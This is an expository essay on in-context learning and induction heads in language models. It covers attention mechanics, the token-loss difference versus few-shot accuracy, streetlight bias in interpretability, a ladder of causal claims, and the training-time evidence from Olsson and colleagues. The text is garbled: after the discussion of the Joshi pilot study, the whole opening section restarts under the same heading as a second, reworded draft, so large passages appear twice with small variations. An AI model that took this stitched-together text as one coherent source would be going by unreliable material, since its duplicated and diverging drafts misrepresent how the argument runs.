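# Crediting broad capabilities to the mechanisms already understood: the case of in-context learning

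## In-context learning and the streetlight problem in interpretability

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task better because of what is in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training has already fixed. A short prompt is enough to show it:

```
France -> Paris
Japan -> Tokyo
Peru -> Lima
Kenya ->
```

A capable model continues with "Nairobi", although nothing in the prompt mentions capital cities. Each of the first three lines is a demonstration (a worked input-output example), and the last line is the query. A prompt with several demonstrations is called a few-shot prompt. If the demonstrations were "France -> Europe" and "Japan -> Asia" instead, the correct answer to the same query would be "Africa".

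*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, brought wide attention to in-context learning. Until then, adapting a model to a new task usually meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 typically got between 10 and 100 demonstrations in its prompt and no further training. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues took no position on whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training.

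Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to explain its outputs. In 2022, a group of them at the AI company Anthropic proposed that most in-context learning might come from induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Many later papers treated this as the standard explanation. More recent experiments have put it in doubt, and they raise the suspicion that researchers gave induction heads so much of the credit partly because they understood them so well.

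### Inside a transformer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are built from a stack of many layers. At each token's position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every component in every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later components read whatever earlier ones wrote. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

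Each layer has two kinds of component. MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, and a layer has many of them running side by side. For the position $i$ that the model is working on, a head gives every position $j$ up to that point a weight $A_{ij}$. The weights add up to one. The head then adds to the residual stream at position $i$ the vector

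$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ settle which positions the head reads, and the matrices $W_O W_V$ settle what it copies from them. At the last arrow in the prompt above, for instance, a head might put 0.9 of its weight on "Kenya" and so carry mostly information about Kenya to the place where the answer is due.

To find out what a component does, researchers can ablate it by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, then measure what changes. But an average over capital-city prompts alone still contains whatever those prompts have in common, so this kind of ablation could miss a head that carries the information "the task is capital cities".

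In activation patching, researchers copy an internal activation from one run of a model into another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, gives the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". The activations that change the answer from Paris to Rome carry the difference between the two prompts. The method cannot detect what both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

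### Two measurements with one name

Researchers have measured in-context learning in two quite different ways, and for several years they used the same name for both.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a few demonstrations. It is most informative when compared with a baseline. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. So the demonstrations added about seven points, and GPT-3 achieved most of its score without them.

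The other measurement needs no task. A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Loss tends to fall as a text goes on, because the model has more context to use. Suppose a model gives the true next token a probability of 5% at the 50th position and 7.5% at the 500th. The losses are about 3.0 and 2.6, a difference of 0.4. The token-loss difference is the average of this difference over thousands of texts.

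Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used this second measurement in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the Anthropic paper that made the case for induction heads, and called it the in-context learning score. They chose it over few-shot accuracy because it is more general and does not depend on the choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviours. Yin and Steinhardt renamed it "token-loss difference" in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) to stop the confusion, and reversed the order of subtraction so that a higher number means more in-context learning.

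Token-loss difference and few-shot performance can measure different things. By the 500th token of a news story, the model has seen the names of the people involved, the topic and the writer's style, all of which lower the loss even though there is no task to learn. A few-shot prompt can be much shorter. Ten capital-city demonstrations take perhaps fifty tokens, so the prompt could end before the first of the two points where the loss is measured. In twelve models, Yin and Steinhardt found that the heads whose removal most harms one measure are mostly different from those whose removal most harms the other. A result about token-loss difference therefore needs separate evidence to support a claim about learning tasks from demonstrations.

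### The streetlight

In an old joke, a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and asks if he dropped them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but he is looking here because this is where the light is.

In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, applied the joke to their own work, calling this sort of research "streetlight interpretability". They had just traced how GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, picks the right name to finish a certain kind of sentence. They had chosen the task largely because it was crisp and algorithmic, and so likely to be easier to explain. They warned that choosing tasks this way favours behaviours that are easy to interpret, and that their task probably gave a poor idea of how hard interpretability is in general. Three years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* applied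 the phrase to all research that traces circuits, the sets of connected components behind a behaviour. According to the review, researchers had deliberately picked tasks that were simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be, and attempts at arbitrary tasks had gone less well.

Induction heads were themselves discovered in models that are easier to understand than large language models. Elhage and colleagues found them in two-layer transformers with no MLP blocks, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an MLP block. They left out the MLP blocks partly because they had had much less success in understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness. This was a sensible way to start, and they did not try to apply their findings to larger models in that paper. But it meant that the first well-understood mechanism for in-context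 learning was bound to be made of attention heads.

The streetlight joke combines two distinct errors. One is studying only the behaviours that current tools can handle. This skews the sample, but each finding can still be correct, and researchers who say openly how they chose the task, as the Redwood team did, mislead nobody. The other error is overattribution, which means crediting a mechanism with more of a capability than the evidence shows it explains. In that case the finding itself is wrong, or at least unsupported, however the task was chosen.

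The first error makes the second more likely. If most known mechanisms were found in easy tasks, a researcher looking for one to explain a new behaviour has mostly those to choose from, and may mistake a partial match for an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* criticises the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a more recent review, notes that an analysis can find a computation that affects a behaviour but miss others that contribute, and that it is hard to tell from the analysis alone whether this has happened.

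### A ladder of claims

"Induction heads explain in-context learning" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. It helps to set them out in order.

| Claim about a mechanism | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It exists | Researchers can find it in a model and describe what it does |
| It contributes | Disabling it hurts performance more than disabling randomly chosen components of the same kind |
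| It is needed | Without it, performance falls to about the level the model reaches with no useful demonstrations |
| It is enough | Performance survives when researchers disable the rival mechanisms, or returns when they supply this one alone |
| It accounts for most of the capability | The evidence that it is needed and enough holds across many tasks and model sizes |

Suppose a model names 80 capitals out of 100 with demonstrations and 10 without. If disabling twenty particular heads lowers the score to 65, while disabling twenty random ones lowers it to 78, the chosen heads contribute. If the score drops to 12, the model needs them, at least for capital cities. Neither result would show whether the heads matter for translation or sentiment, or in a model ten times the size. Model size belongs in the top claim because the balance between mechanisms can shift with it. In the smallest model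 that Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and the main rival mechanism had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but their effects differed in the larger models.

A component can be needed for a behaviour without being enough to produce it, and vice versa. If a model has two groups of heads that can each do the job, each group is enough and neither is needed. A researcher who disables just one of them will see little change and could wrongly conclude that it does nothing. Real models do have backup components like these. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about activation patching. When patching a set of components changes the answer, the researcher has found one way to control the behaviour but has not shown that the set is "the mechanism", because other routes through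 the model may work equally well.

Joshi and colleagues build on a different ladder, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions by the kind of evidence needed to answer them. Questions about correlations are at the bottom, followed by questions about the effects of interventions, and then questions about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence for one level is not enough to support claims at the next. The same rule applies to the claims in the table, and overattribution breaks it by claiming that a mechanism accounts for most of a capability when there is evidence only that the mechanism exists or contributes.

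In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with what its method could establish. About half the claims (53.5%) could be read as stronger than the method allowed. Most commonly, a paper reported an intervention and then referred to "the circuit" or said that a component "encodes" something. Neither I nor Joshi and colleagues would rely heavily on the 53.5% figure.

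## In-context learning and the streetlight problem in interpretability

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task better because of what is in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training has already fixed. A short prompt is enough to show it:

```
France -> Paris
Japan -> Tokyo
Peru -> Lima
Kenya ->
```

A capable model continues with "Nairobi", although nothing in the prompt mentions capital cities. Each of the first three lines is a demonstration (a worked input-output example), and the last line is the query. A prompt with several demonstrations is called a few-shot prompt. If the demonstrations were "France -> Europe" and "Japan -> Asia" instead, the correct answer to the same query would be "Africa".

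In-context learning drew wide attention after Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Until then, adapting a model to a new task usually meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 typically got 10 to 100 demonstrations in its prompt and no further training. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

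Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to explain its outputs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a paper from Anthropic, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that most in-context learning might come from induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. This became the prevailing explanation, but Yin and Steinhardt (2025) challenged it in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* Their results raise the suspicion that induction heads got so much of the credit partly because researchers understood them so well.

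### Inside a transformer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of them are transformers, which have many stacked layers. The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token's position. This vector starts as a code for the token, and every component in every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing, but later components can read whatever earlier ones wrote there. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

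Each layer has two kinds of component. MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, and a layer has many of them running side by side. For the position $i$ that the model is working on, a head gives every position $j$ up to that point a weight $A_{ij}$. The weights add up to one. The head then adds to the residual stream at position $i$ the vector

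$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ settle which positions the head reads, and the matrices $W_O W_V$ settle what it copies from them. At the last arrow in the prompt above, for instance, a head might put 0.9 of its weight on "Kenya" and so carry mostly information about Kenya to the place where the answer is due.

Researchers can study what a component does by ablating it. They set its output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measure what changes. The result depends on which prompts they average over. An average over capital-city prompts alone retains whatever those prompts have in common, so ablating with it could miss a head that carries the information "the task is capital cities".

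In activation patching, researchers copy an internal activation from one run of the model into another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, gives the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". The activations that change the answer from Paris to Rome carry the difference between the two prompts. The method does not detect what both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

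### Two measurements with one name

Researchers have measured in-context learning in two quite different ways, and for several years they used the same name for both.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a few demonstrations. It is most informative when compared with a baseline. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. GPT-3 therefore achieved most of its score without demonstrations, and seeing several added about seven points.

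The other measurement, the token-loss difference, doesn't require a task. A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Loss tends to fall as a text goes on because the model has more preceding text to use. If a model gives the true next token a probability of 5% at the 50th position and 7.5% at the 500th, the losses are about 3.0 and 2.6, a difference of 0.4. The token-loss difference is the average of that difference over thousands of texts.

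Olsson and colleagues used this second measurement and called it the in-context learning score. They chose it over few-shot accuracy because it is more general and does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they conceded that it does not isolate specific behaviours. Yin and Steinhardt renamed it "token-loss difference" to stop the confusion, and reversed the order of subtraction so that a higher number means more in-context learning.

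Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy could plausibly diverge. By the 500th token of a news story, the model has seen the names of the people involved, the topic and the writer's style, all of which lower the loss even though there is no task to learn. A few-shot prompt, meanwhile, could end before the first of the two measuring points, since ten capital-city demonstrations take up perhaps fifty tokens. Yin and Steinhardt computed both measures for twelve models and found that they do diverge. In all but the smallest models, disabling induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference, while disabling a different set of heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy. Researchers therefore need separate evidence before treating a result about token-loss difference as a result about learning tasks from demonstrations.

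### The streetlight

In an old joke, a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. The policeman asks if he is sure he dropped them there, and the man says no, he lost them in the park, but he is looking here because this is where the light is.

In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, traced how GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, picks the right name to finish a certain kind of sentence. They called this sort of work "streetlight interpretability" because they had chosen the task largely for being clearly defined and algorithmic, and so likely to be interpretable. They warned that choosing tasks this way biases research towards behaviours that are easy to interpret, and that their task probably gave a poor idea of how hard interpretability is in general.

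Three years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* applied the phrase to the whole line of research that traces circuits, the sets of connected components behind a behaviour. It argues that researchers had deliberately picked tasks that were simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. Attempts at arbitrary tasks had gone less well.

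Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models that were easier to understand, transformers with two layers and no MLP blocks. GPT-3, by contrast, has 96 layers and MLP blocks throughout. They left out the MLP blocks partly because they had had much less success in understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness. This was a sensible way to start, and they did not try to apply their findings to larger models in that paper. But it meant that the first well-understood mechanism for in-context learning was bound to be made of attention heads.

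The joke conflates two errors. One is studying only the behaviours that current tools can handle. This skews the sample, but each finding can still be correct, and researchers who say openly why they chose a task, as the Redwood team did, have not misled anyone. The other is overattribution, which means crediting a mechanism with more of a capability than the evidence shows it explains. Such a conclusion is unsupported, whatever the reason for choosing the task.

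Studying only easy behaviours makes overattribution more likely. If most known mechanisms came from easy tasks, a researcher trying to explain a new behaviour will be choosing mostly from those, and may mistake a partial match for an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* criticizes the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that an analysis can find a computation that does affect a behaviour and still miss others that contribute, which makes it hard to tell whether the one it found would be sufficient alone.

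### A ladder of claims

"Induction heads explain in-context learning" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

| Claim about a mechanism | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It exists | Researchers can find it in a model and describe what it does |
| It contributes | Disabling it hurts performance more than disabling randomly chosen components of the same kind |
| It is needed | Without it, performance falls to about the level the model reaches with no useful demonstrations |
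| It is enough | Performance survives when researchers disable the rival mechanisms, or returns when they supply this one alone |
| It accounts for most of the capability | The evidence that it is needed and enough holds across many tasks and model sizes |

A model might name 80 out of 100 capitals with demonstrations and 10 without. If disabling twenty particular heads lowers the score to 65, while disabling twenty random ones lowers it to 78, the chosen heads contribute. If disabling the chosen heads lowers the score to 12, the model needs them, at least for capital cities. Neither result shows whether those heads matter for translation or sentiment, or whether similar heads matter in a model ten times the size. The top claim should include model size because the relative importance of mechanisms can change with it. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters,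 induction heads and the main alternative mechanism had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but in the larger models their effects differed.

A group of heads can be enough for a task without being needed for it, or needed without being enough. If a model has two groups that can each do the job, each is enough and neither is needed. A researcher who disables only one will see little change and could wrongly conclude that it does nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about activation patching. When patching a set of components changes the answer, the researcher has found one way to control the behaviour, but has not shown that the set is "the mechanism", because other routes through the model may work equally well.

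Joshi and colleagues build on a different ladder, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions by the kind of evidence needed to answer them. The bottom level covers correlations, the middle level covers the effects of interventions, and the top level covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence for one level is not enough to support claims at the next. The same rule applies to the claims in the table, and overattribution breaks it by claiming that a mechanism accounts for most of a capability when the evidence shows only that the mechanism exists or contributes.

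Loose wording of this general kind seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing each claim's wording with what its method could establish. About half (53.5%) could be read as claiming more than the method could establish. Typically, a paper reported an intervention and then referred to "the circuit" or said that a component "encodes" something. The figure is uncertain because a language model did the first round of rating, seven models repeated it with only moderate agreement, and the rate drops to 47% if phrases like "the circuit" are treated as convention. The study measured only wording, and the researchers ask readers not to take it as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

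The original case for induction heads was more careful than its reputation suggests. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence "preliminary and indirect", and in a table they separately rated the evidence that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and the evidence that they contribute the majority of it. For small models without MLP blocks, they rated the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For large models, they rated the evidence for the majority claim as medium and entirely correlational. If induction heads have been given too much credit, some of the excess probably arose when other people repeated the claim without its qualifications.

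### Four candidate explanations

Induction heads now have company. The main candidates are:

- Induction heads: attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.
- Function vectors: vectors built from attention-head outputs that make a model perform a task without demonstrations.
- Task recognition: the model uses the demonstrations to identify the task or its set of possible answers, and relies on its training for the rest.
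- Label retrieval: the model finds demonstrations in the prompt that match the query and copies their labels.

The capital-city prompt shows that literal copying cannot fully explain in-context learning. The prompt's last token is an arrow, and the tokens that followed earlier arrows were Paris, Tokyo and Lima. Copying any of them would give the wrong capital. The correct answer, "Nairobi", appears nowhere in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights.

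Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study the opposite kind of task. Their demonstrations label sentences about pleasant experiences "foo" and sentences about unpleasant ones "bar". The model could not have learned that pairing in training, so it has to get it from the prompt, where the answer is available to copy. Both tasks count as in-context learning, but a mechanism that handles one perfectly might be of little use on the other.

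The four candidates are only partly rivals, because they describe different kinds of thing. Task recognition explains what the demonstrations are for, and a function vector could carry the recognised task to the query. Label retrieval is an algorithm, and Gao and Gao describe the heads that carry out its last step as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class". These heads match the query to sentences of the same class, whereas ordinary induction heads match identical tokens.

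Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) go further in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. They call it misleading to treat attention heads and vectors as separate explanations, since the heads produce the vectors. In their account of classification tasks, early layers separate the internal states of queries with different answers, and later layers align those states with the answer tokens. Induction heads and task vectors (close relatives of function vectors, taken from the residual stream) both belong to the later stage.

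Still, the candidates are not all the same mechanism. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes four circuits that can each do in-context learning, including a generalised induction head and a "task recognition head" with a quite different structure. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish induction heads that copy single tokens from induction heads that copy whole words by meaning. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

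The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning therefore depends heavily on how broadly one defines "induction head". Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads narrowly, by whether a head copies correctly when a string of random tokens repeats, and Yin and Steinhardt identify them with much the same test. A broader definition could include any head that matches part of the prompt and copies from it. This would make the claim much easier to defend, but evidence gathered with the narrow test would not automatically apply to the broader class.

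## Evidence from training: induction heads appear as in-context learning improves

Much of the evidence that induction heads explain in-context learning comes from when they form. They appear early in training, at about the same point that a language model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues found this pattern across dozens of models and argued that the heads probably cause most of the improvement.

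### The induction circuit

An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B. If the pattern continues, the next token is C.

At every position, the previous-token head puts most of its attention weight on the position just before and copies that position's token forward. Each position then holds information about its own token and the one before.

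| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing useful |
| 2 | B | "Preceded by A" |
| 3 | C | "Preceded by B" |
| 4 | A | "Preceded by C" |
| 5 | B | "Preceded by A" |

The induction head does its part at position 5, where the current token is B. Like any attention head, it sets its weights by comparing vectors. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the current position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ from each position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets:

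$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

In an induction head, the query represents the current token, while each key represents the token before its position. If B is at positions 2 and 5 and C is at position 3, the query at position 5 matches the key at position 3. The head then copies C from position 3, which makes C a more likely prediction.

The circuit doesn't depend on what A, B and C are, so it works on sequences that never appeared in training. It needs two layers because in the first layer, position 3 holds only its own token, and its key contains no information about the B before it.

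To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers give it a string of random tokens, repeat the string, and check where each head puts its weight. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula for this prefix-matching score. For a string of $n$ tokens shown twice, it is

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

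The earlier copy of token $i$ is at position $i-n$, so $i-n+1$ is the position right after it. For A B C A B C, the score averages the weight that position 4 gives to position 2, position 5 to position 3, and position 6 to position 4. If those weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. The tokens are random so that a head cannot score well by relying on which words usually go together. Olsson and colleagues also test for copying, by checking that the head's output raises the probability of the token it attends to.

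### What changed during training

Olsson and colleagues took snapshots of 34 transformers as they trained. Most were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had no MLP blocks. Six were full-scale models, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion.

In-context learning, measured by the token-loss difference, jumped rather than improving gradually, and it did not improve more in bigger models. The difference was below 0.15 until a model had read about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training. In the small models the jump came somewhat earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens.

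Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never had the jump. The overall training loss also had a visible bump in this window, which is unusual because most new abilities barely change a loss averaged over so many tokens.

The researchers then compared predictions from before and after the jump on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. Most of the changes involved repeated text. The models got better at finishing "The Dursleys", which had already appeared, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies whatever followed the same text last time would cause these changes.

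"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence that induction heads drive most in-context learning in large models as "preliminary and indirect", but describes its arguments together as a "relatively strong, though not conclusive" case.

### Six arguments on the ladder

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and rated the strength of each. The last column below uses the ladder of claims, which is stricter than their ratings.

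| Argument | Models | Kind of evidence | Highest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when token-loss difference jumps | All sizes | Correlation | They exist |
| Making induction heads easier to form brings the jump forward | One and two layers | Intervention on the architecture | They contribute |
| Disabling induction heads lowers the token-loss difference | Up to six layers | Intervention on the trained model | They are needed (without MLP blocks); they contribute (with them) |
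| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | 13 billion parameters | Hand-picked examples | Such heads exist |
| The weights show how the heads work | Two layers, no MLP blocks | Analysis of the mechanism | They exist and should contribute |
| Large models' training curves look like small models' | All sizes | Analogy | None by itself |

The architecture experiment was ingenious. The researchers let each head blend the key at every position with the key from the position before:

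$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the value of $s$, between 0 and 1, for each head. In the example, the key at position 3 now contains some of B's key, so a head can find the right place without relying on another head. One-layer models with this change did develop the jump, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed the model and the jump changed as a result. However, the change gives every head access to the previous token, so it might also help mechanisms other than induction. The researchers concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, and that bigger models could have other mechanisms too.

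The researchers considered the ablations their strongest evidence. They disabled one head at a time in the small models while freezing the attention weights of all the heads, so that later heads still attended to the same tokens. In models without MLP blocks, almost all of the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. The method suits these models because their output is close to a sum of each head's contribution. This is not true of models with MLP blocks, where disabling a head can disrupt an MLP block that was responsible for the effect. The researchers called the result for those models only suggestive.

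Disabling heads one at a time can also make them look less important than they are. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model to label images by matching them to examples in the prompt. Disabling its strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and disabling any other head in that layer had almost no effect. With only the strongest head left on in that layer, the model reached 98% accuracy. The weaker heads could compensate when the strongest was disabled. So the small-model ablations could have either overstated or understated the heads' importance.

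Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the full-scale models, partly because of the compute required. They estimate that the compute for a full set of ablations grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so the 13-billion-parameter model would need about 10,000 times as much as the 13-million-parameter one. Other researchers have since disabled heads in larger models.

The analysis of weights is convincing in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. The only other candidate the researchers saw there was simple copying heads, which they could rule out because one-layer models also have them but lack the jump. They had no comparable way to rule out alternatives in a 40-layer model.

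The causal evidence therefore covered only models with up to six layers. Olsson and colleagues had shown that large models also contain induction heads, and it would be strange if heads that copy repeated text did not help to predict it. This supports, at least informally, the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models. The stronger claim, that they account for most of it, rested on timing and on a resemblance to small models.

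### Could something else cause both?

Olsson and colleagues pointed out that induction heads and better in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause. An induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer, so the jump may mark the point at which models learn to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results. Larger models have more heads, which allows more of these other combinations. Above some size, the other combinations could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. The researchers called this the most compelling alternative they could see.

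The timing is also imprecise in the large models, which had only 14 or 15 snapshots each. The snapshots came at doubling intervals, so only about one fell between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Even if induction heads had formed well before or well after in-context learning improved, the two changes could have looked simultaneous.

Other changes also happen around the time induction heads appear. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), Aoyama and Wilcox define the transition by two kinds of attention pattern: induction heads and heads whose attention follows the grammatical links between words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that such heads emerge alongside a peak in how well a model's predictions match human reading times. When this many changes happen close together, their timing is weak evidence that any one of them caused another.

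Aoyama and colleagues found that they could predict when induction heads would form without knowing how big the model was. Their formula for the number of training tokens is

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of texts the model reads per training step, $C$ is the length of each text in tokens, and $T$ is a constant of about 570,000. Its predictions correlated almost perfectly with the observed values ($r = 0.986$) in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula puts the change at about 46 million tokens if the model reads 16 texts per step, and at about 400 million if it reads 512.

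The small and full-scale models in the 2022 study used texts of the same length and began with about the same number of tokens per step, so the formula predicts that induction heads form at similar times in all of them. Any other mechanism whose timing depended on the same settings would form at the same time as induction heads in every model, so the 34 models provide far fewer than 34 independent observations.

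The same experiments suggest a possible shared cause: repetition in the training text. When Aoyama and colleagues held $B$ and $C$ fixed and increased the proportion of training texts with repeated word pairs, induction heads became stronger. When texts were 16 tokens or shorter, which leaves little room for repetition, none formed. The reliability of the repetition mattered most. In artificial text where a recurring token was followed by the same token as before only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. Training on repetitive text favors induction heads, but it plausibly also favors any other mechanism that uses earlier text.

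However, induction heads clearly deserve credit for a sharp rise in accuracy in the image-labelling model of Singh and colleagues. Labels were random in every prompt, so the model had to use the examples. Before induction heads formed, it was already making some use of the prompt. It had learned to pick one of the two labels shown there, which gave it 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among all five possible labels. Accuracy then rose sharply to nearly 100% as induction heads formed, and by then disabling the connection from first-layer heads to the output made almost no difference.

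Singh and colleagues argue that snapshots of training can give only correlational evidence, so they fixed chosen activations throughout training and observed how the timing of the abrupt change shifted. They traced this change to three smaller circuits that develop smoothly and interact. One of them copies the label to the output, a step that most earlier work had treated as easy. The same approach could be applied to a language model by suppressing induction heads during training and testing whether in-context learning still develops. Later researchers have trained models with copying suppressed.

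### What the jump measured

Suppose one in ten tokens around the 500th position continues a phrase from earlier in the text, and training raises the model's probability for those tokens from 1% to 20%. The loss on each falls by $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. Even if the model improves at nothing else, the token-loss difference grows by 0.3, about the size of the jump Olsson and colleagues observed.

These numbers are invented, but the Harry Potter comparison suggests that something similar happened. Olsson and colleagues took the improvement on repeated text as a sign that induction heads caused the jump. It is, but it is also a reason to doubt that the jump reveals much about other kinds of in-context learning. If the measure mostly reflects how well a model predicts repeated text, any mechanism that predicts repeats will appear to explain the improvement.

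A second oddity supports the same conclusion. After the jump, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had about the same token-loss difference. The larger model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, long before the 50th. The measure therefore largely misses whatever large models do better with a short stretch of context. Olsson and colleagues called the constant score strange. They showed that the similarity between models did not depend on the choice of positions, and suggested that an equal gain is harder for a large model, which starts from a lower loss. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that models with the same score could be using different mechanisms.

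The in-context learning score could also stay at 0.4 while the mechanism within a model changed. For this reason, the researchers considered their argument stronger for the jump than for the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt later found that some heads start as induction heads and turn into something else as training continues.

### Two definitions of an induction head

The term "induction head" changed meaning between two papers published less than three months apart. Elhage and colleagues introduced it with a mechanistic definition, based on heads in a two-layer model whose workings they could read from the weights. In that model, a previous-token head shifted the keys by one position. Olsson and colleagues could not do the same analysis in large models with MLP blocks, so they defined the term by behaviour, based on the tests with repeated random tokens.

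They were open about the switch and the reason for it. But *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a former Redwood Research researcher, describes how readers confuse the two definitions. For example, a text may introduce induction heads as a two-step circuit, then add that they may account for most in-context learning. The circuit comes from tiny models, while the claim about in-context learning concerns heads that passed a behavioural test. The essay notes that many people wrongly came to believe that researchers had worked out how induction heads operate in large models.

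Heads that pass the test may use different mechanisms. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a circuit that works with positions instead of tokens. In the A B C A B example, an earlier head would find the previous B and copy its position, 2. The induction head would then read the token at position 3.

The textbook circuit is incomplete even in simple two-layer models. In a replication contributed to the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced each head's attention weights with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from disabling the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, the simple rule avoided about 65% and matching on two tokens in a row added another 10%, leaving roughly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

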